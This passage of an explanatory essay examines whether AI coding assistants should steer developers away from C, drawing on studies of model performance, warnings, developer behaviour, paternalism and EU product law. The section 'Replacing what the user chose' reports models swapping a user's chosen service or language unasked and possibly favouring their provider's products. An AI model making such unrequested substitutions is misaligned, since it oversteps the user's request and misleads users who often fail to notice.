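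Models did much better in Rust and Go than in Erlang and Racket. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 74% in Rust and Go, compared with 76% in the five most popular languages. Weaker models had more trouble with Rust, and Qwen3-Turbo solved only 2% of the Rust problems. Two of the five models did better in Rust than in C, and three did worse. Compile errors caused about 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures in Rust. An agent can read these errors and try again, which may be why the newer agents that Wu and colleagues tested solved about as many problems in Rust as in Python.

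Coding tools had more trouble building complete applications with less familiar frameworks (ready-made structures for web programs). Gu and colleagues had three tools build 17 ordinary web applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks. They passed error messages back to the tool but gave no other help. The tools usually succeeded within three attempts with the most popular combinations, but many applications needed more than five attempts or never worked with the Rust-based one. This isn't a fair measure of Rust itself, because the frameworks in that combination are much less common than the language, but it shows what a user might run into after accepting an assistant's suggestion to build a website in Rust.

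None of this shows that assistants change which languages people use. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from a language's existing popularity. They measured how well models perform in each language, not which languages developers chose afterwards.

GitHub's own figures have the same limitation. In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python as the language with the most monthly contributors on the site, while coding agents were spreading quickly. Agents may have contributed, because TypeScript's compiler catches some of their mistakes. But TypeScript had been growing for years, and many popular web frameworks had begun to use it by default for new projects. Models' tendency to choose Python was at least not enough to keep it in first place.

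Better evidence could come from a sudden improvement in one language. Suppose a new model is much better than the last one at Rust but only slightly better at everything else. If its users then start more Rust projects, and similar developers who use other models don't, the model probably caused the increase.

The loop could help or hurt memory safety. It would favour C and C++ as well as Python, Java and JavaScript, so it would not move firmware away from C, and it would make it harder for a new memory-safe language to gain users. Rust seems to have enough public code to avoid the worst of this, at least with the stronger models.

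### Replacing what the user chose

In the cases above, the user left the choice open. Models also sometimes replace something the user has already chosen, but the best measurements of this cover online services and software libraries rather than languages.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) began *The Invisible Hand* with an incident from their own experience. One of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service. GPT-3.5, given the same request, found and fixed the bug.

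The researchers then asked seven models to work on existing code and collected 571,057 answers. In 11,582 of them (2.0%), the model replaced the user's service with another provider's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often, at 3.9%, while DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 did it least, at 1.4%. Replacements were most common when the model was debugging a program or translating it from Python to Java, and occurred in only 0.3% of answers when it was adding tests or a new feature.

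Some of the replacements in translated programs may have been unavoidable, because a Python library doesn't always have a Java version, but that doesn't explain the replacements made during debugging. A rate of 2% is high for a tool that people use constantly, since it would mean 20,000 replacements in a million edits. When the researchers showed people examples, 87% didn't notice the change and accepted the code.

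A switch from C to Rust would be easier to spot, since the file looks different and a C compiler rejects it. It could go unnoticed for longer if an agent also edits the build instructions, especially if the developer never opens the file. *Programming Language Confusion* (2025) describes models that sometimes write in a different language from the one requested, apparently because they mix languages up rather than to serve a goal such as security.

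Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against unrequested changes of this kind, but assistants may not always follow them. Nobody had asked for the replacements in the provider study. If a company trained its assistant to favour Rust, the assistant could sometimes switch to Rust without being asked, even if the company had intended it only to make a polite suggestion. The company would need to measure this before release.

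#### Instructions that reduce switching

Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions meant to stop the replacements. They used a smaller set of prompts, many chosen because they had caused replacements before, so all the rates are much higher than 2%. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

| Instruction added to the request | Answers that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|
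| None | 30% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 44% |
| Don't change the service | 20% |
| Use this particular service | 10% |

Asking for fairness made the results worse. Naming the service worked best but still failed one time in ten on these difficult prompts. By analogy, the pump team is right to specify "Language: C" in its project file rather than only ask the agent to respect the team's decisions. The team should also have its build reject files in other languages, in case the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

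#### Whose preference it is

When the models wrote new code, their use of cloud services didn't always match each provider's market share. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the cloud market, according to a report the researchers cite, but only 2% of the models' programs for cloud hosting used it. Amazon, with 32% of the market, appeared in more than 30% of those programs.

Gemini preferred Google's services more often than most of the other models did. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) have since examined this favouritism directly in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* Programming languages are less obviously commercial, but companies have interests in them too. Google created Go, for example, and Apple created Swift. There might be an excellent security reason for a Google assistant to move users from C to Go, but users would find the assistant easier to trust if Google had published the policy.

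### How often models mention a flaw

An assistant that leaves the user's choice alone can still warn about it. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models volunteer warnings, using questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another.

One study used 300 questions that included insecure Python or JavaScript code but asked about something else. In one of them, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code also switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept the traffic. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all fixed the extra characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

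Somebody on Stack Overflow had pointed out the flaw in half of the questions. The researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code in the other half, where nobody had, so that the models couldn't rely on having seen it in training. Three of the researchers then read all 900 answers.

| Model | Warned when people had pointed out the flaw | Warned when nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
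| Llama 3 | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

Overall, the models warned in 22% of their answers. The rate in the last column may be lower because models partly repeat warnings from their training data, or because the flaws people had noticed were easier to spot. The study can't separate these explanations because the two halves contained different questions.

The models were most likely to mention passwords or keys written into the code and private information in logs, but they mentioned even these less than a third of the time. They almost never noticed path traversal. When they did warn, more than 90% of their warnings explained the cause of the flaw, compared with 82% of the warnings from people on Stack Overflow.

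### Silence and ignorance

A model can fail to warn about a flaw because it doesn't detect it, or because it detects it but leaves it out of its answer. These failures need different remedies. A follow-up test by Sajadi and colleagues helps distinguish them, although the researchers designed it to find better prompts.

The researchers took 50 questions on which no model had warned, 25 from each half, and put them to GPT-4 again with "Address security vulnerabilities" added at the end. GPT-4 now warned about 25 of the 50 flaws, 19 that people had pointed out and 6 that they hadn't. It had evidently been able to find these flaws before but hadn't mentioned them. When the researchers then added a description of each flaw from CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, GPT-4 dealt with 44 of the 50. Most of the other failures had therefore come from not recognizing the flaw.

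In 4 of the 50 answers, GPT-4 addressed the security flaw but not the user's question. One user had asked how to prevent duplicate entries in a database and got advice about handling login details instead. An assistant trained too heavily to give warnings might do this more often.

Models have become far better at finding flaws since then, so failure to spot a flaw should explain fewer missing warnings today. Their tendency to mention flaws without being asked may not have improved as much, because a model that is excellent at finding vulnerabilities when asked can still answer only the question it was given.

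These rates don't show how often models would comment on a user's choice of C. The researchers tested only Python and JavaScript, and every program already contained a specific flaw. They also examined 102 conversations from 2023 in which developers discussed security with ChatGPT, and buffer overflows didn't come up in any of them. A model doesn't need to find a flaw to say that Rust would check lengths automatically. Every capable model has this information, so whether it makes the remark depends only on whether it judges the remark worth making. Models might therefore mention Rust much more often than they mention flaws, or they might hardly ever mention it because the user has already named a language.

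### Measuring what assistants say about new C code

A direct test would start with requests for new C programs, vary the circumstances, and check whether the assistant gives the advice to the people who can use it. An assistant giving advice would mention Rust to most people writing servers and hardly ever to the pump's engineer, while one that mentions it in 60% of all answers, whoever is asking, is attaching a disclaimer.

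| Request | What a well-judged assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Parser in C for a public server, no reason given | Write C and usually mention a safer language once |
| Parser in C for the pump, certified compiler mentioned | Write C and hardly ever mention another language |
| Sorting exercise for a C course | Write C and hardly ever mention another language |
| Parser for a public server, no language named | Choose a memory-safe language and say which |
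| Parser for a small chip, no language named | Ask what the chip supports, or state an assumption |

Researchers could write 20 versions of each request and send each version to every model 10 times. With 200 answers per row, a measured rate of 50% would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if the wording makes a big difference. Unrequested switches are probably rarer, so measuring them would take more answers. If the true rate were 2%, as it was for services, about 1,000 answers would measure it to within one point.

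Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer would record the programming language it used, whether the code checked both lengths, and whether the answer named a safer language. They should count remarks about the code separately from remarks about the language. They should also check the facts, because a warning that exaggerates the danger or recommends a Rust compiler that doesn't exist for the chip is worse than no warning.

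The test should use the products developers use as well as the bare models. Twist and colleagues deliberately left out standing instructions, but commercial coding tools come with long ones, which could suppress or encourage warnings. With agents, the researchers would also need to record whether the warning appeared in the plan or only after the code.

Each session should continue for several more requests, because a single-request test would miss repeated warnings. In half of the sessions, the user could later connect a test-bench parser to the internet, which would show whether the assistant raises the matter again when the risk changes.

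## Whether developers act on warnings they did not ask for

A suggestion to use Rust takes up the user's attention whether or not they follow it, so it is only worth making if it sometimes changes what people do. No published study seems to have tested whether such suggestions affect which language developers choose. Studies of other security advice suggest that developers follow it readily in some conditions and almost completely ignore it in others.

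### Developers who don't think about security

A website should store its users' passwords as hashes, the results of a calculation that is very hard to reverse, with random data called a salt mixed into each one, and never as readable text. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the registration code for a social network. They told half of the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others, all of whom stored the passwords as plain text. Some students who knew a lot about security didn't apply that knowledge, while some who knew very little wrote secure code.

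A second study brought the total to 40 students. Of the 20 who were told to store passwords securely, 12 did so, compared with none of the 20 who were told nothing about security. More than half of those who wrote insecure code said they would have done better for a real employer.

To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers to do a similar job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They left one freelancer out of the comparison because he guessed that it was a study. Of the 21 freelancers whose job description asked for secure password storage, 13 provided it at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 21 whose description didn't mention it.

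If a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers wrote back, "Could you also store it securely?" Of the 18 who received this message, 12 switched to hashing, usually within a few hours. But only four of the 12 used a strong method, while the other eight used a fast hash without a salt, which gives much weaker protection. Of the six who did not switch to hashing, three used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

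One sentence from a paying client was enough to change most people's code, though it included no instructions for making the code secure. An assistant lacks a client's authority, so its suggestions would probably have less effect.

A general reminder can achieve very little. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew the researchers would judge their solutions on security, but only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot, and nobody wrote a fully secure solution.

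### Advice that developers followed

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues tested much more specific advice in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018). They modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to print a warning whenever a program used a weak method. The warning gave the file and line, an explanation of what could go wrong, replacement code, and instructions for switching the warning off. They then had 53 Python developers write code to store an encryption key and encrypt some text, using either the modified library or the ordinary one.

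Developers fixed 8 of the 11 insecure solutions that triggered a warning (73%). With the ordinary library, they fixed 1 of 22 similar solutions. Five more people saw a warning and dropped out of the study. Counting all five as failures lowers the rate to 8 in 16, which is still far above 1 in 22.

The study's conditions favored the warning. The developers were volunteers, every warning was correct, and the fix often meant changing one or two lines. Moving from C to Rust is a much bigger change. The developers were also seeing the warning for the first time, and Gorski and colleagues left the effect of repeated warnings to later research.

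At Facebook, whether developers acted on warnings depended heavily on how they received them. The company's analysis tool Infer looks for memory errors and other bugs in several languages, including C++. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the Infer team first ran it nightly on the company's Android code and assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to suitable developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

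Facebook's developers offered two explanations. A problem from a nightly list forced them to drop their current work, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. A comment on a new change also usually reached the person who had just written it. Timing wasn't the only difference, though. The nightly runs covered the whole codebase, while review comments normally covered only newly introduced problems, and developers may have cared less about bugs in code that had seemed to work for years. A remark about Rust is like a review comment if the parser is new, but more like an item on the nightly list if the user is editing a 20-year-old C program.

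Google limits how often the tools that comment during its code reviews can post warnings that developers don't act on. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls a report an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action in response, even if the report was correct. Fewer than 10% of a tool's comments may be effective false positives. Developers can click "Not useful" on a comment, and if too many do, Google disables the tool until its authors improve it.

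Google set the limit after several attempts to get engineers to fix bugs had failed. Hardly anyone used an early dashboard of bugs. In a week-long campaign in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed only 640 (16%), although many of the rest described real bugs. Google also found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it turned its most reliable checks into errors that stop the program from compiling. It does this only for checks that never reject correct code, and a rule against C would not qualify because it would reject correct C programs.

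Google counts a warning as a false alarm if the developer doesn't act on it, so the advice about Rust is a false alarm if the pump's engineer agrees with it but keeps C for a good reason. Advice about languages would almost certainly exceed Google's limit of 10% false alarms. But Google set that limit for tools that examined around 50,000 changes a day. An assistant that makes one remark per project can succeed far less often and still do more good than harm.

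### Advice that people ignored or resisted

People who see the same warning many times stop paying attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. Much of the evidence comes from web browsers. Gorski and colleagues summarize a series of studies in which many people continued past warnings about insecure connections even after researchers had improved the warnings. The researchers recommended showing fewer of them. Familiarity with a website also affected whether people ignored a malware warning about it. Similarly, someone who has written C for twenty years without a known break-in may feel that a warning about C doesn't apply to them.

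Two of the studies in the summary concluded that the risk of habituation falls after a week. Spacing out remarks about Rust might therefore help people notice them, but it wouldn't make the remarks more useful to someone who has already decided. In another study, the team behind Google's Chrome browser couldn't make its warnings much easier to understand, but far more people heeded them once the design favoured the safe choice. This is better evidence for making a safe language the default than for explaining the dangers of C more clearly.

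Advice can also backfire. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom may want the restricted option more, a response called reactance. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports four experiments on it with 438 students. In one, 90 students compared four granola bars, two of them clearly better, and read a health magazine's verdict on one of the better two. Some believed they might receive the bar they chose, while others expected a random one.

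| What students expected to receive | Chose the bar when the magazine recommended it | Chose the bar when the magazine advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| The bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| A random bar | 75% | 44% |

The advice backfired only when the choice was real. In a similar experiment with cars, 92% of the students who scored high on a test of reactance, the tendency to resist pressure, chose the car a motoring magazine had advised against, compared with about half of the other students. Advice from a stranger at a shopping mall had no clear effect, so a more respected adviser may also provoke more resistance.

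These experiments are weak evidence of how programmers would respond. The decisions were trivial or hypothetical, and everyone received a recommendation before choosing, so it is hard to say how far the advice moved people from their original preference. The mechanism itself has better support, since *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports strong evidence for it from an online experiment on advice with 955 people.

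Fitzsimons and Lehmann limit their conclusion to advice given after someone has formed a preference. It may therefore apply to a user who asks for C by name, but a user who leaves the language open has little reason to resist a recommendation.

### Assistants that speak up while people program

Until recently, most coding assistants waited for a request. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested one that could message users unprompted, which it did 398 times. Users engaged with 53.3% of these messages, found 12.1% disruptive, and ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. The messages generally worked well when a user had just finished one part of a task. Messages after every completed block of code were too frequent, and users ignored about half of them. Treating a pause as a request for help was also a mistake, since the user might be concentrating. Users preferred to try solving a problem themselves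 before asking for help.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers over five days of their normal work. The assistant, built into a programming tool from the company JetBrains, offered unrequested suggestions about code quality at three points:

| When the assistant spoke | Occasions | Developer opened the suggestion | Developer dismissed it |
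|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved to the project's history) a finished change | 155 | 52% | not stated |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said the suggestions that appeared after a rejected edit were like an advertisement. A remark about Rust right after a user asks for C could have a similar effect, because the assistant would be questioning a choice the user has just made.

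The figures in the table show how often developers opened a suggestion, not how often they changed their code, so they can't be compared with Facebook's 70%. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. Kuo and colleagues found that response rates stayed stable over the five days, but this is weak evidence against habituation, because the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over that time and the people who found the suggestions most annoying may have been the first to stop.

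Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion they hadn't requested, compared with 101 seconds when they started the conversation themselves. Kuo and colleagues think the unrequested suggestions were easier to understand because they fitted the work in progress. Developers may instead have examined them less carefully, which would be a bad sign for advice as consequential as a change of language.

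### When a warning is worth giving

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) argues that an agent should learn to estimate the cost of an interruption from what it can observe. That cost is one part of a simple rule. An assistant should give a warning if

*p* × *H* > *A* + *T*

where

- *p* is the chance that the warning changes the decision,
- *H* is the harm avoided if it does, minus the extra work of the change,
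- *A* is the cost of the user's attention, and
- *T* is the loss from users taking later warnings less seriously.

Here is the rule for two remarks about Rust, with invented numbers.

The first remark concerns a new network parser. Suppose writing it in Rust would save the team 100 hours of dealing with vulnerabilities and add 20 hours of other work, so *H* is 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes. If 5% of users would switch, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 4,800 = 240 minutes. Reading the remark takes 1 minute. Suppose the team will also receive 50 other warnings this year, worth an average of 30 minutes each, or 1,500 minutes in all. If the remark makes the team 0.1% less likely to act on them, *T* is 1.5 minutes.

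The second example is the tenth such remark to a team working on a 20-year-old C codebase. The benefit of switching falls to 20 hours because the team would have to mix languages. The team has ignored the previous nine remarks, so the chance that it acts on this one is perhaps 1 in 10,000. It is also getting irritated, so the damage to later warnings is 1%.

| Invented values | First remark, new parser | Tenth remark, old C codebase |
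|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision (*p*) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Net harm avoided (*H*) | 4,800 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| **Expected benefit (*p* × *H*)** | **240 minutes** | **0.12 minutes** |
| Attention (*A*) | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Lost trust (*T*) | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Total cost (*A* + *T*)** | **2.5 minutes** | **16 minutes** |
| Worth giving? | Yes | No |

The first remark would be worthwhile even if only 1 in 1,900 users switched. It would also be worthwhile if the chance of switching were ten times lower and the loss of trust ten times higher, because the benefit would be 24 minutes and the harm 16. The tenth remark would be worthwhile only if it persuaded at least 1 team in 75.

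The rule also gives sensible results in other cases. For a student's sorting exercise, there is almost no harm to avoid. For the pump, *p* is close to zero, and *H* could be negative because a switch might leave the team without a certified compiler. But suppose the assistant notices an unchecked length in the old C codebase, the team has a 50% chance of fixing it, and a fix would save 20 hours. The warning then saves an expected 600 minutes, so even an assistant that has stopped mentioning Rust should report the bug.

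The calculation counts only the team's own time. Including harm to the software's users would raise *H* and justify more warnings. The rule also leaves out any duty to inform, such as a doctor's, which might apply even when a warning is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

### How to give the warning

In a study by Kuo and colleagues, developers were most receptive to unrequested suggestions after committing a change. That is a good time for an assistant to mention a missing check, but a remark about Rust still belongs in the plan.

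The assistant should be as specific as the PyCrypto warning. An experienced programmer learns nothing from "C is unsafe," but "this length comes from the sender, and Rust would check it automatically" identifies the danger and the line. Small changes in wording can also matter. Google had a correct check that developers complained about roughly once a week because they misunderstood it. The complaints stopped when Google rewrote the message to state the rule directly.

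To limit reactance, the assistant can add a fact about Rust without advising against C. This is a reasonable precaution, but Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubted that rephrasing would remove the problem. They suggested that a firm might do better to recommend nothing to customers who had reacted badly before. An assistant can drop the subject after one rejection, unless the risk changes.

The total number of messages an assistant sends matters, as well as the number about Rust. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where a very important signal can get lost. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* proposes an inbox where developers can inspect suggestions the agent has held back. The agent could put a minor point about language choice there and interrupt only for something serious.

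A concrete alternative would probably help most. Freelancers told only to store passwords securely often chose weak methods. The PyCrypto warning included code for developers to use, though two still appeared to have trouble getting it to work. An agent can avoid this problem by offering a complete Rust parser that already builds and passes the project's tests, if the user wants to compare it with the C version. This would be too much work for a human adviser, but it may take an agent only minutes. Users who keep C also need a ready-made alternative, such as the `copy_body` function described earlier.

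### A trial with real projects

The older studies covered passwords, encryption, bug reports, browser warnings and consumer goods, and none tested advice about which programming language to use. The newer studies of assistants that offer unprompted advice didn't test this either, and their samples are too small to show much about whether people eventually follow the advice.

A company with a popular coding assistant could run the decisive trial. It would recruit teams that agree to take part in research on their assistant's behaviour, without telling them which behaviour. When one of them asks for a new network-facing program in C or C++, the assistant would respond in one of five randomly chosen ways:

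1. Write the program without mentioning another language.
2. Mention a memory-safe language once, in the plan.
3. Mention it once, after writing the code.
4. Mention it once in the plan and offer a working version for comparison.
5. Mention it at every major change.

The company should assign whole teams to a group, because colleagues pass on the advice and their annoyance with it. The main outcome to measure would be the language of the code in use six months later. Measuring what developers think of the advice is not enough. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred advice from AI, but that neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when money was at stake.

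The trial also has to measure lost trust, the least certain number in the rule. It could use the design of *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which varied whether an AI sometimes withheld advice during six decisions, then measured how readily people accepted its advice on two more. In the language trial, the assistant would later report a real bug, such as a missing length check, to every team. If teams that had heard about Rust at every change fixed fewer of these bugs, the repeated remarks would have done measurable harm.

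If 2% of teams switched without any remark and 5% switched after one, the company would need about 600 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 1,400 in each group to detect a fall from 70% to 65% in the share of teams that fixed the later bug. A large company could reach these numbers. Simulated users would not be a good substitute. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* warns that simulated developers can behave differently from real ones.

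A trial of this size could still miss a small but worthwhile effect. With the invented numbers above, a remark is worth making if it persuades 1 user in 1,900, but detecting an increase from 2% to 2.1% would take more than 300,000 teams per group. If the trial found no difference in language choice and no loss of trust, a single remark would still have little downside and might help. If it found a clear loss of trust and no switching, the assistant should not comment on the choice of language when a user has named one, and should focus on making the C code safer.

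## Who bears the risk and who is entitled to decide

Whether a coding assistant should try to talk a team out of using C depends on who would suffer if the code has a flaw, and on whether the person asking for C has the right to accept that risk. A trial could measure how often a remark about Rust changes a team's mind, but it couldn't determine whether the assistant should be trying to change it.

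### Risks people take with what is their own

The classic argument for letting people make their own choices comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may force an adult to do something only "to prevent harm to others". Mill thought an adult's own good was a good reason to argue with them, but not a sufficient reason to force them. An assistant that recommends Rust and then writes C is therefore well within Mill's limits.

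Mill gives the example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them cross. Writing a parser in C is a risk of this kind, and the assistant always has time to give a warning, so Mill's emergency exception can't justify an unrequested switch to Rust.

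Philosophers use "paternalism" to mean interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which is interfering only when the person may not be choosing knowingly and freely, from hard paternalism, which is overriding even an informed choice. Mentioning Rust to someone who copied C from an old tutorial is at most soft paternalism. Refusing to write C for an engineer who has weighed the alternatives, because Rust would be better for them, is hard paternalism. Respect for autonomy doesn't depend on the user being right, and someone may want to write a slow, fragile program in C simply because they enjoy the language.

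A user who hasn't named a language hasn't made a choice for the assistant to defer to. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that whoever arranges people's options can't avoid influencing them, and may as well do so helpfully if people can easily choose something else. On this view, a memory-safe default is a reasonable nudge.

The usual reply is that a default is still a choice made for someone. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Many more of them saved, but many also stayed at the low contribution rate the company had picked. A user who gets Go by default may similarly keep it for a program that needs a faster language. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that nudges that work through inertia, unlike giving people reasons, reduce their control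 over their choices.

An assistant can answer much of this objection by naming the language it chose and explaining why, though that doesn't make a large system any easier to change later.

### People who never chose the language

All of this assumes the user bears the risk. If the parser goes into a home router, the router's owners bear it. They didn't choose C and usually have no way to find out which language the manufacturer used. Steering the programmer for the owners' sake isn't paternalism, and Mill's principle doesn't protect a choice that harms people who never agreed to it.

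Router owners can't easily protect themselves through their choice of product. Chiara (2025) describes a market failure in the security of connected devices that affects consumers' health, safety and fundamental rights. A buyer can compare two routers' prices but not how many memory errors each contains, so a manufacturer that spends more on safer code may gain nothing from it. In *Support the call for Memory Safety incentives in EU cybersecurity policies*, Van de Pol likewise blames the slow adoption of memory-safe technology on a lack of short-term economic incentives.

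This is a strong objection to leaving everything to the user, but it has limits. Attackers never use most flaws, so the harm is uncertain and should count for less, though it still counts. Suppose writing a component in C instead of Rust adds a 1% chance of a break-in that makes 100,000 people lose two hours each. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 × 2 = 2,000 hours. In the previous section's invented example, the team itself would save 80 hours by switching, and a remark was worth making if 1 user in 1,900 acted on it. If we also count outsiders' losses, 1 in 50,000 would be enough. The number of people exposed can therefore matter more than anything in the code. If only ten people used the program, their expected loss would be 12 minutes.

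The harm also depends on an attacker committing a crime, and the attacker deserves most of the blame. But anyone who connects a parser to the internet should expect hostile messages. A locksmith who fits a lock that any key opens has let the household down, even though someone else commits the burglary. The programmer owes outsiders reasonable care, but not a guarantee against break-ins.

The most important limit is that a team can protect outsiders without changing language. If a router's C parser checks lengths, runs in a sandbox and has been proven not to crash, the router's owner has little reason to care that the parser isn't written in Rust. Weerman, in *Safe from the Fundamentals*, objects that separate safety tools depend on every programmer choosing to do the work. Some will skip it and rely on everyone else's, so Weerman wants languages to make memory safety mandatory. This is a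 good argument about teams that check their code only when they remember to, but it is weaker if an agent runs the checks after every change.

### Four cases

The right response depends on who could be hurt, but also on how much the assistant knows and who else will examine the program.

| Program | Who bears the harm | What the assistant can know | Who else checks the code | Proportionate response |
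|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private hobby program in C | Mainly the user | Only what the user mentions | Usually nobody | Safer code in C; one remark is optional |
| Student exercise set in C | Almost nobody | Often that it is an exercise, from the wording | A teacher | Safer code in C, with the checks explained |
| New internet-facing server in C, used by millions | The server's users | That it is exposed, if the request or project shows it | Reviewers and perhaps a security team | A question before starting, then safer code in C if the team confirms |
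| Medical device firmware in C | Patients | Little about the hardware, tests or approvals | The manufacturer's testers and, for many devices, outside assessors | Safer code in C; one remark if the design is still open |

If the hobby program displays readings from the user's own weather station, the user can accept nearly all of the risk. The assistant doesn't need to mention Rust unless the user later asks for help publishing the code or opening the program to the internet.

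Giving the student Rust code would defeat the purpose of the exercise. The student probably most needs to understand the missing length check, so the assistant should show how the overflow happens. That protects the people who will use the student's later programs better than a remark about Rust would.

The case for steering is strongest for the server, because millions of people are exposed, none of them is in the conversation, and the team can still change language easily. Asking about the language before any code exists is a small imposition on a team that is about to spend months on the project. Refusing to help would be excessive, because the team could then write the server by hand or with another assistant, possibly without the length checks.

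Higher stakes don't always justify more steering. A memory error in the firmware of a pacemaker that receives its settings by radio could kill a patient, who had no say in the programming language. But a sudden switch to a compiler nobody has tested on that chip could also kill a patient, and so could a program that stops at a failed bounds check and doesn't restart safely. The assistant should leave the choice of language to the manufacturer's specialists but be strict about the code itself. For example, it should refuse to remove a length check unless another part of the device demonstrably does the same job.

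### What European law requires

The European Union has two new laws that allocate these risks. One of them, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirmed that the act's reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026. These duties apply to both new products and those already on the market.

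A manufacturer must now send an early warning within 24 hours, and a full notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and for a severe incident, within one month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

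The main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products with security appropriate to the risks, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and use suitable techniques to limit the damage from an attack. Manufacturers that violate these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Routers and operating systems are among the products that face stricter assessment.

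The Act's essential requirements name no programming language, and its preamble calls them "technology-neutral", so a manufacturer can comply using C. But the manufacturer must document its assessment of the product's security risks, and may therefore have to explain why C was acceptable for a parser that strangers can reach. The Act also nudges users toward security, since products should, where applicable, install security updates automatically by default and give users an easy way to opt out.

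More specific advice about languages could still come. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026. Technical standards will add detail, but the one on generic security requirements was still being drafted in March, according to Compliance & Risks. Van de Pol, who helped write a public call for memory-safety incentives, found that European policymakers lacked awareness of the issue.

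The second law governs who pays when a defective product hurts someone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The original text applied to products marketed after December 9, 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction extended it to products first marketed on that day.

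Each member state has to turn the Directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith counted only three that had finished by late summer. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

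The Directive doesn't mention programming languages either, but several of its rules bear on the choice:

- **A better product elsewhere doesn't prove a defect.** The existence of a Rust router doesn't by itself make a C router defective.
- **A warning doesn't cure a defect.** A manufacturer can't escape liability by printing "contains C code" on the box.
- **An attacker's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.** If the router was defective, its maker owes the injured person full compensation even though someone else broke in.
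- **Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect.** Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, shipping a product with a known exploitable flaw could make a claim much easier to win.

A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence would rarely help with a missing length check, and AI tools that find such errors weaken it further.

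The Directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not leaks or purely financial losses. If an attacker uses the parser's overflow to delete a family's photos, the family may have a claim. If the parser instead reveals the family's password because a message claims 200 bytes but carries only 10, they would have to rely on other law, such as data protection rules.

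The four cases also fall under different rules. Non-commercial open-source software is outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and the liability Directive, and a student's exercise never reaches the market. The Act covers the server if the manufacturer of a product, such as a phone app, built it to make the product work, but not if it only runs an ordinary website. The Act excludes medical devices because they have their own safety regulations. The Directive includes them and sets a particularly high safety standard for devices that keep people alive.

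### The position in the United States

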